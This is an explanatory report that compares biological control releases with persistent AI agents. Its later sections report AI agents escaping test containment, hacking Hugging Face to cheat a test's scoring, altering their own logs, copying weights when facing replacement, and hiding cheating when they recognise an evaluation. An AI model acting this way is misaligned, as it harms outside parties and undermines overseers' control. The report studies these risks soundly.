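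If an organism meets these standards, the committee weighs its benefits against its remaining harms. According to Environment Guide, regulators must consider the nature of each harm, how likely it is and how large it would be. They grade the size of both harms and benefits on the five-step scale that Suckling and Sforza adapted for their survey of weed control: minimal, minor, moderate, major and massive. For example, occasional nibbling on a common native shrub might be very likely but minimal, while the loss of a rare plant would be massive even if it were unlikely.

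Regulators who use the scale have to state their reasoning, but they still have to weigh the benefits against the risks themselves. Nobody can calculate how many moderate benefits to farmers would justify a small chance of a major loss to a native insect, and the people who gain are often not the ones who care most about what is lost.

| | United States (weeds) | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | APHIS | An independent committee of the EPA |
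| Who else can hold up a release | The receiving state and, in practice, the Fish and Wildlife Service | The Ministry for Primary Industries, until identity and disease checks are complete |
| Public comment | 30 days | 30 working days, with a possible hearing |
| Consultation with Indigenous peoples | After APHIS has decided to support the petition | Before the application |
| Role of benefits | Cannot offset likely harm to a protected species in an ordinary review | Weighed against harms after the minimum standards |
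| Time | 3 to 15 years, including testing | 100 working days, excluding testing |

The two times are not directly comparable, because New Zealand's applicants also spend years on tests before the 100 days begin.

New Zealand can also approve a conditional release, which falls between containment and unrestricted release. When officials proposed this option, a Ministry for the Environment paper suggested that it would suit biological control because conditions would let regulators monitor risks and manage them better. Conditions work best while the organism is still confined to a few places.

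New Zealand's government introduced the *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Amendment Bill* on May 11, 2026, according to the Ministry for the Environment. The bill's explanatory note describes a simpler way to turn a conditional release into one without controls. The bill would also let the EPA's chief executive decide applications that the authority has not publicly announced, though the authority would have to announce any application likely to attract significant public interest.

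### The IUCN guidelines for moving species

Conservation translocations have their own guidelines, issued by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a body of governments and conservation groups. The guidelines have no legal force of their own, but IUCN describes them as the field's reference standard on its *Conservation Translocation Guidelines* page, which still lists the first version, from 2013. IUCN also published separate guidance, *Guidelines on responsible translocation of displaced organisms* (Sherman, Menon and colleagues, 2025).

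IUCN (2013) asks planners to first consider alternatives, such as restoring habitat, controlling predators or doing nothing. Planners should also have strong evidence that whatever wiped out a lost population is gone or much weaker. They then assess whether the project is feasible. The new site must suit every stage of the species' life, in every season and in the climate expected there. People who live nearby must have a say, and funding must last long enough to cover all the essential work, including monitoring.

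The risk assessment covers the population that supplies the animals, the species already at the destination, disease, interbreeding, local livelihoods and finances. IUCN defines risk as the probability of a harmful event combined with its severity, and warns that a lack of data does not mean a lack of risk. It says planners should not move a species outside its native range if high uncertainty remains.

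Planners also have to consider how the risks change while they wait. Suppose a project needs 50 animals. Taking them from a population of 5,000 removes 1% of it, but taking them from a population of 200 removes 25%. If the population shrinks during a delay, the rescue can become more dangerous for the species it is meant to save, while the danger to species at the destination stays the same.

The strict rule on uncertainty can conflict with the need to act quickly. Biologists know least about how a species will affect a new area when it has never lived outside its native range, and such a species may also soon go extinct. IUCN recommends formal decision methods that make the value judgments and gaps in knowledge visible, but these methods cannot determine how much uncertainty is acceptable.

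### Disease screening and the Mallorcan toads

Every animal carries microbes, so planners cannot release one that is completely free of infection. IUCN treats quarantine before release as a basic precaution for most projects. The stress of confinement can harm animals, but it can also reveal hidden infections. Screening should be more thorough when the animals travel farther. The most worrying microbes are those that infect many species and have no known history at the destination.

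A program to rescue the Mallorcan midwife toad spread a disease to wild toads. Zoos bred the toads in captivity, and conservationists began returning them to Mallorca in 1989. Researchers later found that wild toads there were infected with the chytrid fungus, which attacks the skin of amphibians and has caused declines and extinctions around the world. In 2008 they traced the infection to the breeding program, where the toads had probably caught the fungus in a facility that also housed frogs from South Africa.

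Scientists did not identify the fungus until the late 1990s, so nobody could have tested the first toads for it. The program could still have reduced the risk by keeping the toads away from amphibians from other continents, which would have protected them from unknown diseases as well as known ones.

The infection was also unusually hard to remove. Biologists treated tadpoles with an antifungal drug, but the tadpoles became infected again when they returned to their pools. The team then cleared the fungus from most of the sites by treating the tadpoles and disinfecting the pools. Such a cleanup was possible in the few small mountain pools where the toads lived, but it would be far harder in a river system or a forest.

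### Release design and exit strategy

IUCN's advice on the release itself is mostly about helping the population survive. Planners choose the age and season that suit the species and often spread releases over several years and sites, so that one drought or storm does not kill the whole population. They may raise hatchlings in enclosures until they are large enough to escape most predators, or teach captive animals to avoid danger. More than 90% of seeds may die, so plant projects often combine seeds with young and adult plants.

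A small trial release can show whether the old threat has gone. IUCN recommends a trial only if people will monitor the results and can reduce or reverse any unacceptable effects, a condition that is easier to meet with tortoises than with insects.

Every plan should also include an *exit strategy* for stopping or reversing the release. IUCN describes using one if the population fails to grow despite all efforts, so that further spending makes no sense, or if it causes unacceptable harm. Before the release, planners should decide which signs would trigger the exit and how long they will tolerate them. They should also ask whether removing the animals would be humane and acceptable to local people.

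Stopping a failing project is much easier than reversing a successful release, because managers only have to end their support or relocate the survivors. IUCN acknowledges that removing a population may be possible only very soon after it establishes, when harm may not yet be visible. It also warns that repairing serious damage can be very expensive and that the project's own budget will not cover it.

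An exit strategy therefore needs triggers that occur before the harm. If managers plan to remove a fish once it has reduced a native species, they will probably act too late. A better trigger might be the first fish found outside the release spring, provided that someone checks regularly and has the money and equipment ready to remove it. USDA's monitoring plan for the tamarisk beetle had no such trigger.

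### From quarantine to wide release

Biologists usually release biological control organisms in stages, so that they can stop if something goes wrong. They test an insect in quarantine, release it at a few sites and then distribute it more widely. In the United States, APHIS can require the destruction of quarantined organisms when their permit expires or is revoked. Revoking a permit does not bring back organisms that are already outdoors. The agency's manual therefore treats any removal from containment without escape-proof safeguards as a release.

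Rabbits in Australia provided the clearest test of this approach. They had damaged farms and native plants for more than a century, and in the early 1990s scientists imported a virus that kills them, then known as rabbit calicivirus. The scientists exposed more than two dozen other species to it in a high-security laboratory and found no disease. To learn how well it spread among wild rabbits, they then began trials in March 1995 in fenced pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometers off the coast of South Australia.

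By October, the virus had escaped from the pens and reached the mainland, probably carried by flies, and rabbits were soon dying hundreds of kilometers inland. By a common estimate, it killed 10 million rabbits within eight weeks. The government approved a nationwide release in 1996, but by then the virus had spread through much of southern Australia. Rabbit numbers fell sharply in the dry interior, where native plants began to recover, and no other species is known to have suffered from the disease itself.

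The scientists correctly predicted which animals the virus would infect, but they were wrong to think an island could contain it. The outcome was good because they had tested the virus thoroughly in the laboratory. If the tests had missed a vulnerable native animal, the trial could have caused the disaster it was meant to help prevent.

New Zealand's farmers also wanted the virus. Officials declined an application to import it in July 1997, but by late August it was killing rabbits on the South Island, where farmers had smuggled it in and spread it themselves. A refusal protects a country only as long as the people who want the organism cannot get it. The farmers, like the Utah officials who moved tamarisk beetles, could get the organism because someone else had already released it.

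New Zealand's *Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996* addresses the problem seen at Wardang Island. Before approving an outdoor trial in containment, the authority must consider how likely the organism is to escape despite the controls, and what it would do if it escaped. In effect, the authority should approve a trial only if it could accept the consequences of an escape. For trials of genetically modified organisms, it must also require that the organism and its heritable material be removed or destroyed at the end.

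A trial is also short compared with the time an organism takes to show its effects. According to iBiocontrol, control organisms usually take one to three years to establish, and sometimes five to 30 years to reach their full effect on a weed. Envirolink's *Review of a draft prioritisation tool for National Biocontrol Collective funded work* gives the example of the heather beetle, which New Zealand released in 1997. The beetle began to kill large areas of heather on the country's Central Plateau only after about two decades. A two-year trial would have suggested that it had little effect on heather or anything else.

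### How much monitoring happens

Monitoring after release is widely recommended. The International Code of Best Practices, a voluntary code that weed biologists drew up in 1999, calls for checks on the target weed and on other species that might be harmed. It also tells practitioners to stop releasing organisms that do not work. *Fighting neobiota with neobiota* (Sun, Müller-Schärer and Schaffner, 2022) supports using released insects to control weeds, but describes quantitative monitoring after release as sporadic because most of the money goes into finding and testing new organisms.

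Researchers in New Zealand do much more, surveying the whole country to see whether released organisms attack other species. Quentin Paynter, who works on these programs, told Undark that the surveys had found no major damage to crops or native species, but that occasional attacks had shown the team how to improve its tests. He also credited the surveys with public support for biological control in New Zealand.

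Heimpel and Wright both said there is too little monitoring in the United States. APHIS helps pay for monitoring, and the Geological Survey considers monitoring plans when it reviews petitions. But all five steps of the permitting process in the manual come before the release, so none requires APHIS to review the results and decide again.

Heimpel blamed how research is funded. Funders will pay to fight a pest, but once an insect has controlled it, the pest no longer justifies a grant. Kayri Havens, chief scientist at the Chicago Botanic Garden, added that monitoring is expensive and that American science faces budget cuts.

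So support ends just as a known risk is rising. Insects that have exhausted their weed sometimes move onto nearby plants, as the loosestrife beetles did. If the money stops when the weed declines, there may be nobody to see how far the damage goes or whether it ends.

Surveyors also need to check many sites. Suppose an insect attacks a native plant at 5% of the sites where the two live together, and surveyors always notice an attack. If they visit 10 sites, they have a 60% chance of finding nothing. If they visit 60, the chance falls to about 5%. A report of no damage is therefore useful only if it also gives the number of sites visited.

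### The dispute over caution

Heimpel, Hinz and Wright think regulators pay too much attention to what a release might do and too little to what happens without it. For example, the emerald ash borer, an Asian beetle, threatens North America's roughly 8 billion ash trees. Daniel Gruner, who studies the beetle's natural enemies at the University of Maryland, said most people accept that some harm to native insects would be a smaller loss than the ash trees. Pesticides have side effects too, and land managers cannot spray a whole mountain range.

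They also argue that releases have become safer. Hinz told Undark that the share of weed-control organisms known to attack plants other than their targets has kept falling, to about 5% of those released between 2009 and 2016. But those organisms had been outdoors for only a few years when her team counted them.

Sun and colleagues cite an even stronger figure, that predictions from tests before release are more than 99% accurate for 313 established organisms. This figure probably counts individual predictions, most of them correct forecasts that an insect would ignore a distant relative of its food plant. If it counted organisms, at most three of the 313 could have been misjudged, but the 2019 review by Hinz and colleagues described four organisms that attacked plants researchers had tested and judged safe, and many more attacks on untested plants. The 99% is therefore a poor guide to the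 chance that a new release will have unexpected effects.

The critics include Daniel Simberloff, Svata Louda and Havens. Sun and colleagues summarize their objections: forecasts of direct and indirect effects are uncertain, many released organisms do little to control the weed, and too few people check the results. Havens thinks it takes years or even decades of monitoring to understand a project's effects, and worries that a starving insect could evolve to eat a new plant. Biologists have not documented such a shift, which Paynter called "vanishingly rare" because it would require several genetic changes at once.

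Louda's own work best supports the critics' concern about undetected harm. She was already studying native thistles in the Nebraska Sandhills when the thistle weevil *Rhinocyllus* reached her sites in the early 1990s, about 25 years after its release. She could connect the decline of Platte thistle to the weevil because she had earlier records, which exist for few wild plants.

Supporters answer that economic studies, mainly from Australia and South Africa, found that weed control by released insects returned between 8 and more than 3,000 times its cost. These returns are largely avoided damage and spending on weeds, so the decline of a wild thistle with no market value would hardly affect them.

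Wrongly refusing an insect is also easier to correct than wrongly approving one. Regulators can later approve an insect they refused, as USDA did with the starthistle weevil, although the weed keeps spreading in the meantime. They usually cannot undo a release. That is a good reason for caution when a weed is doing slow damage and there are other ways to control it, but a much weaker one when waiting could lead to an extinction, as with Hawaii's wiliwili tree, because an extinction cannot be undone either.

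Better monitoring would either reveal the harm that critics suspect or give supporters stronger evidence that there is little of it. Regulators could also approve useful organisms with more confidence if they knew how earlier ones had turned out. New Zealand's experience suggests that such monitoring is possible, but someone has to keep funding it after the pest has stopped being a problem.

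## How persistent AI agents resemble released organisms and how they differ

A beetle that biologists release to control a weed feeds itself, breeds, and flies to the next plant without help. Most AI agents in use today run on a company's computers, stop when people stop paying for them, and multiply only when people start more of them. The resemblance is closer for agents built on models that anyone can download, and would be closest for an agent that could copy itself from one computer to another.

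Much depends on who holds the model's *weights*, the file of numbers that training produces and a computer needs to run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, and customers' agents send requests to those servers. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, alter and share the model.

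| | Released organism | Agent on a provider's model | Agent on a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps it going | Food, hosts and a suitable climate | The provider's computers, a paid account and credentials | Any computer that is powerful enough, and credentials |
| Who makes copies | The organism | The people who deploy it | People, and in laboratory tests the agent itself |
| How it spreads | By its own movement and with people | More people deploy it | People pass on the file |
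| How it changes | Mutation and natural selection | The provider updates the model, and the agent's memory grows | Anyone with a copy can alter it |
| Who can trace it | Surveyors, if they look | The provider, through its logs | Often nobody |
| What stops it | Removing every individual | Closing the account or shutting down the model | Finding every running copy and every stored file |

### What keeps an agent running

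Every organism depends on things it does not make. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that viruses are an extreme case, because the host supplies all the machinery that copies them. An agent that runs on a provider's model is about as dependent, because it needs the provider's computers for each step of its work, and accounts, passwords and a means of payment to act on other systems.

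California's vedalia beetle population collapsed after the beetles had eaten the scale insects. An AI agent can keep running after its work is done, because a timer can keep restarting it for as long as the payments go through, even if its owner has forgotten about it. But the provider can close the account at any time, while nobody has similar control over the beetles' food supply.

An agent that could pay its own expenses would be harder to cut off. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes agents that might sustain themselves with a cryptocurrency wallet, social media accounts and connections to other services. Earlier models managed many of the separate tasks required, such as renting computers from a cloud provider, but they failed to combine them and had particular trouble with identity checks.

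### Who makes the copies

People make nearly all copies of AI agents and can start thousands in a day. Beetles take generations to reach such numbers, but nobody can stop their population from growing past a chosen size.

Language models rarely favor copying themselves when nobody suggests it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) put five models in scenarios where they had to approve or reject copying an AI system, though the copy would not help with the task. On average, the models approved a copy of themselves in 15% of cases and never approved a copy of an unrelated system. When the models were told that they were plural, for example that they were a set of weights or a line of related models, approval for copying unrelated systems rose to between 13% and 29%. Their preference for copying themselves also grew, and they approved their own copies at least a third of the time.

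*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they were under operational pressure and had access to a computing cluster. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. A beetle inherits its drive to breed, whereas an AI agent's tendency to copy itself depends on its training, instructions and situation. Developers can therefore reduce the tendency, but they can also increase it by accident.

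### What replication tests have measured

The British government's AI Security Institute built RepliBench to measure whether an AI agent could copy itself, not whether it would. Its tests cover the separate skills an agent would need to obtain a model's weights, obtain computing power, set up a copy, and keep access to the computer afterwards. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on a group of 11 tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

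The models did best at the early stages and worst at setting up copies and keeping access. The Institute thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

Scores for separate skills overstate what a model can do from start to finish. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages would complete all four only about 13% of the time. Repeated attempts raise the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, but the score measured the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. On a single task, a model that succeeds 7% of the time would score 52% by that measure.

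Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence in 2026. On an isolated network, they told an agent to break into a second computer and set up a working copy of a model there. They counted a run as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The table shows some of the results, with the share of all runs calculated from the published counts.

| Model doing the copying | Successes | Share of runs without a refusal | Share of all runs |
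|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The first percentage is the better measure of ability, because the second includes the models' refusals. Refusals are a real safeguard, but people can often remove them from an open-weight model. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the figures are probably too low for late 2026.

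The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves because their weights were on their companies' servers, so the researchers had them copy Qwen3.5-122B instead. An agent running on Opus 4.6 installed a copy 81% of the time, but its offspring would be a weaker model, which succeeded 19% of the time.

In one run, the researchers gave a single instruction to Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model small enough to run on one data-center processor. The model started on a rented computer in Canada and copied itself to a computer in the United States. That copy spread to Finland, and the Finnish copy spread to India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened.

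The researchers made replication easier by telling the agents to do it, giving each target one simple weakness and no other defenses, and supplying targets with the powerful processors that a copy needs. Even so, success was uncommon when each copy had to start the next attack itself. Qwen3.5-122B managed it in 2 of 32 runs. At that rate, a copy would need an average of 16 attempts to produce one successor. If copies were shut down before making that many, the population would shrink, as it does below the critical size in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

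In October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether models could find vulnerable devices, copy themselves there and continue without human help. According to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could complete many of the steps but struggled with the whole sequence. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic estimated that small models would be able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. It expected them to spread slowly and depend on poorly secured computers.

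### How agents spread and change

An animal has to reach a place to do harm there, but an AI agent can act on a distant computer while its model stays where it is. Even an agent that never copies itself can therefore affect systems its deployer has never heard of.

Ideas can also pass between agents without anyone copying a model. *Mind Viruses* (2026) studies messages written to get an agent to adopt an idea, store it in its memory files and pass it on. These messages spread more like a disease than like a species, much as the chytrid fungus reached Mallorca in the released toads. The ones that the researchers managed to create had to state openly that they were meant to spread, and stronger Claude models generally refused to pass them on, though somebody might still write a subtler one.

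Organisms copy themselves imperfectly, which is why the tamarisk beetles could adapt to southern summers. A copy of a weight file is exact, so Hintze concludes that a model that reproduces by copying its file does not evolve. To test whether other kinds of reproduction would allow evolution, Hintze built tiny models that each produced a description of themselves, from which a new model was trained. In one line of descent, 14 or 15 of every 20 descriptions were perfect copies. The rest contained errors, all of them fatal, because nearly any random change breaks a program. When Hintze added text that had no function, later generations inherited an error in that text.

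These models had about a million parameters. When Hintze tested a real language model, it passed on only part of its knowledge to the successor it taught. Natural selection also tends to reduce copying errors. Organisms can never eliminate them, but software can, and some of Hintze's populations did and stopped evolving.

AI agents change in other ways, some of them faster than evolution. Their memories grow, and a provider can replace the model behind them overnight. Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported that a testing lab had also seen agents switch models themselves, without human instruction. An agent that does this may keep its memory and its access to other systems but no longer run on the model its developer tested.

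### The attack on Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence of what a large group of agents can do on the open internet comes from an accident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with the dates of the events.

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on an internal server that supplied software to many agents, asking any agent with the file to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own, turning the server into a message board. By May 26, some agents had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an OpenAI team saw both the unauthorized access and an agent using the board.

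On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software weaknesses. Staff traced the activity to agents using the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 4, the agents' heavy use made the server fail. OpenAI took it offline the next day, repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

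The repairs wiped the agents' message board. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, the staff who made the repairs did not know the board existed, and the agents had another within two days. Responders had identified the board on June 27, but according to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of it in early July, so the information had evidently not reached the people who needed it.

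The agents reached the internet again on July 8, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face's service. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents only on July 20, after another internal alert, and then stopped the test.

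That was 23 days after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If staff had stopped ExploitGym on June 27 and kept it off until they understood the message board, the July attack would probably not have happened.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and given many of them tasks that were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 found the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat on it.

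### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside systems, and in August it found a fourth from January. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models were told there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

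Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. An internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it usually continued when Anthropic reran the episode.

Claude Mythos 5's behavior worried Anthropic the most. The model published harmful software in a public library, and 15 systems installed it. It then used access gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, it kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite strong evidence to the contrary. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

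Anthropic called the behavior biased reasoning and recklessness, and said its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. In each run, one model worked alone. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

The first three incidents involved six runs among the roughly 141,000 records that Anthropic searched, or about one in 23,500. This rate is a poor estimate of how often a model with internet access would cause harm. Anthropic chose records of runs in which models could have had internet access, but many may not have had it, so the rate among runs that did could be much higher.

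### Escapes from testing

None of these events was a planned release. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the more capable of its two models as an internal prototype that it never intended for the public. Both companies had turned off safeguards that protect their public products and told the models to attack something. The nearest parallel in biology is the rabbit virus that escaped from its trial pens on Wardang Island.

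Ordinary agents therefore probably behave less harmfully than these incidents suggest. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when they ran with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. But the companies tested their own safeguards against incidents they already understood, and blocking those is easier than catching new ones.

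Agents in everyday use also overstep, on a smaller scale. Axios reported that an Australian man asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a full gym class, and the assistant used a flaw it found in the booking system to remove a stranger from the list. Because a member of the public was using it, this agent is closer to a released organism than the laboratory agents were, but a single anecdote cannot show how common such behavior is.

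The escapes are also poor evidence about whether agents can establish themselves, because the models ran on computers the companies controlled, even though their actions reached other people's systems. If OpenAI's agents had copied themselves to Hugging Face's computers and continued running there, stopping the test would not have stopped them.

They are much better evidence about containment. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrongly thought their tests were closed off. The biologists on Wardang Island made the same mistake, but they had already tested the virus on other species. The companies were running their tests to find out how dangerous the models were, so they had less reason to expect an escape to be harmless.

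### Speed, coordination and goals

The Hugging Face attack developed much faster than biological invasions typically do. Within a few hours of the first message on the new board, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and by that afternoon nearly all the agents using the board were taking part in the attack. The cactus moth, by comparison, turned up in Florida 32 years after its release on Nevis.

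The agents also divided the work. One assigned tasks to hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail the test, because the results would help the others. Wijk and colleagues judged that the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even over a long run. Ants also cooperate, but they cannot explain a new technique to hundreds of others within hours.

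An organism's diet limits the direct harm it can do, which is why host-range tests work as well as they do. An agent searches for ways to reach its goal, so the systems it may affect depend on what it finds. Hugging Face was relevant to the agents' assigned tasks only because it might hold clues about the scoring. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that many different goals can lead an agent to seek the same things, such as more resources and its own continued operation.

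Goals can also limit harm, because an agent may finish its task or give up on it, while a cane toad has no task. Activity against Hugging Face fell by July 12, partly because the agents had found nothing there that helped them trick the scoring.

### Who can trace an agent

A provider can in principle know where every agent on its models is and what it has done, because each step passes through the provider's computers and leaves a record. No survey of a released insect, such as the tamarisk beetle, has come close to this coverage. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access, used a model to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no further case as severe as the four.

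Records of what agents do help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic's first search missed the records that contained the fourth incident, which came to light about seven months after it happened. The records may also be false. A released mouse may hide from traps, but it does not alter the trapping records, whereas some of OpenAI's agents worked on ways to alter the logs of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small alterations in about 7% of the records they evaluated.

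Tracing an agent is harder from the victim's side. Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had broken in, but the two companies didn't confirm whose it was until they compared evidence on July 20. If the agents had been running on a downloaded model, there might have been no other company with logs to compare.

### What stops an agent

Unlike a biologist who has released a species, a provider can update all its agents or shut them down. A new filter or a corrected model reaches every agent that depends on it at once. OpenAI stopped the test on July 20, the same day it connected the attack with its agents. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model and its close relatives and locked their weights.

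Even so, on July 29 OpenAI found another version of the model still in light use. Finding every running version had taken nine days, even though the model had never left the company. Shutting down an agent also does not undo its changes to other systems, just as removing a weed does not restore the plants it crowded out. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. On July 19, agents running on a different model had found material from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

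Much of the attack had ended before anyone at OpenAI intervened. By the morning of July 12, many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators. A limited run is somewhat like sterility in a released fly, because the harm fades unless people keep starting new agents. Persistent AI agents lack this protection because their owners want them to keep running.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. The developer can take down the download page, but existing copies remain, just as beetles already in the field remain after their release permit is canceled. The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can quickly and cheaply remove an open model's safeguards. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), authorities might be able to stop further copying if only a limited group has the weights, but it would be extremely difficult to verify that nobody had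 made another copy.

A stored model file is more durable than a population of organisms in that it needs no food and does not age. A model could therefore come back years after its last running copy stopped, as a weed comes back from seed in the soil. But a stored file is also much safer in that it does nothing until someone runs it. An agent that kept copying a published model to new computers would be like the cane toad, but a published model that people use for ordinary work is not.

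In late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If the gap stayed the same, open models would have matched Opus 4.6, with its 81% success rate at copying, between June and October 2026. A replicating agent built on such a model would have no provider to cut it off, so defenders would have to disable every copy. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND report on extreme measures that might remain, such as shutting down the global internet or disrupting electronics on the ground with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Either would do far more damage than trying to eradicate the tamarisk beetle, which USDA decided against partly because the attempt could have harmed other species.

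## Which release practices carry over to AI agents

Most persistent AI agents run on a provider's computers, so the company that releases them can set their number, read their records and switch them off, which biologists can't do with a released species. Six practices from species releases have a counterpart in AI, and each can be tested on an imaginary product, a persistent agent that shops for its users. Each agent holds a payment card and store logins, watches prices, reorders household goods and asks for refunds. The company selling it plans to release it to 100 users, then 10,000, then a million.

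### Choosing what to test against

Biologists test a weed-eating insect first on the weed's closest relatives, the other plants it is most likely to eat. The same method would work for AI agents only if some tests were related closely enough that a model that passed one would probably pass the others.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, of how safely agents behave, and ran twelve models on four of them. It measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every test ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 when the rankings have nothing in common. W was 0.10, so a model's rank on one benchmark was not a useful guide to its rank on another. The four benchmarks cover only three kinds of risk, and a larger set might contain groups of tests that agree.

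*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) ranked models from four companies by how often a judge model found fault with their answers in everyday conversations. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to draw out deception and other serious misbehavior. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether small faults predict serious ones or whether both rankings reflect a model's general quality.

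Biologists who test insect-eating insects cannot rely on relatedness either, so they add species that share the pest's habitat to their tests. Choosing by habitat is a better model for AI. An agent's habitat is whatever its permissions let it reach, so a tester can start from those permissions when listing what to test. The list for the purchasing agent might begin like this.

| Distance from the task | What is there | Example of a test |
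|---|---|---|
| The task itself | Approved stores and the payment card | A store raises the price between the search and the payment |
| Other uses of the same access | Subscriptions, gift cards, refunds | A free trial turns into a paid subscription |
| Systems that the access opens | The inbox that receives order confirmations | An email tells the agent to send its store login |
| People who never agreed to it | Sellers and other shoppers | Many agents want the same scarce item |

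A list of an AI agent's possible targets is less complete than a botanist's list, because an agent can find a new target by reasoning, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face.

Li and colleagues found that existing benchmarks mostly test pressure from outside, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page, and seldom test failures that begin inside the agent. One such failure can occur in a persistent agent when its working memory fills up and its software condenses the contents into a summary. If the summary drops an instruction such as "confirm before acting", the agent carries on without it. An hour-long test may end before this happens. The company should run its purchasing agent long enough to fill the memory several times, and check after each summary that the agent still asks before it buys.

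### Tests that overstate risk and tests that may not

A no-choice test usually overstates how dangerous an insect is, so biologists can be fairly confident in a good result. An AI model may recognize that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) and behave better, so a good result is weaker evidence of safety.

AI models now commonly suspect or recognize that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests new models before their release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in 96% of cases. Constantin (2026) reported in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being tested.

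A model can recognize a test without acting on it, so researchers also try to measure how that recognition affects its behavior. Anthropic examined signals inside Mythos 5.2 during automated behavior tests. In 43% of the transcripts, those signals linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look better or worse.

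Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give more direct evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they added it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark. The same sentence lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, the comparison used one task, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds more widely, a test whose prompt identifies it as a benchmark could understate Fable 5.2's cheating about fivefold.

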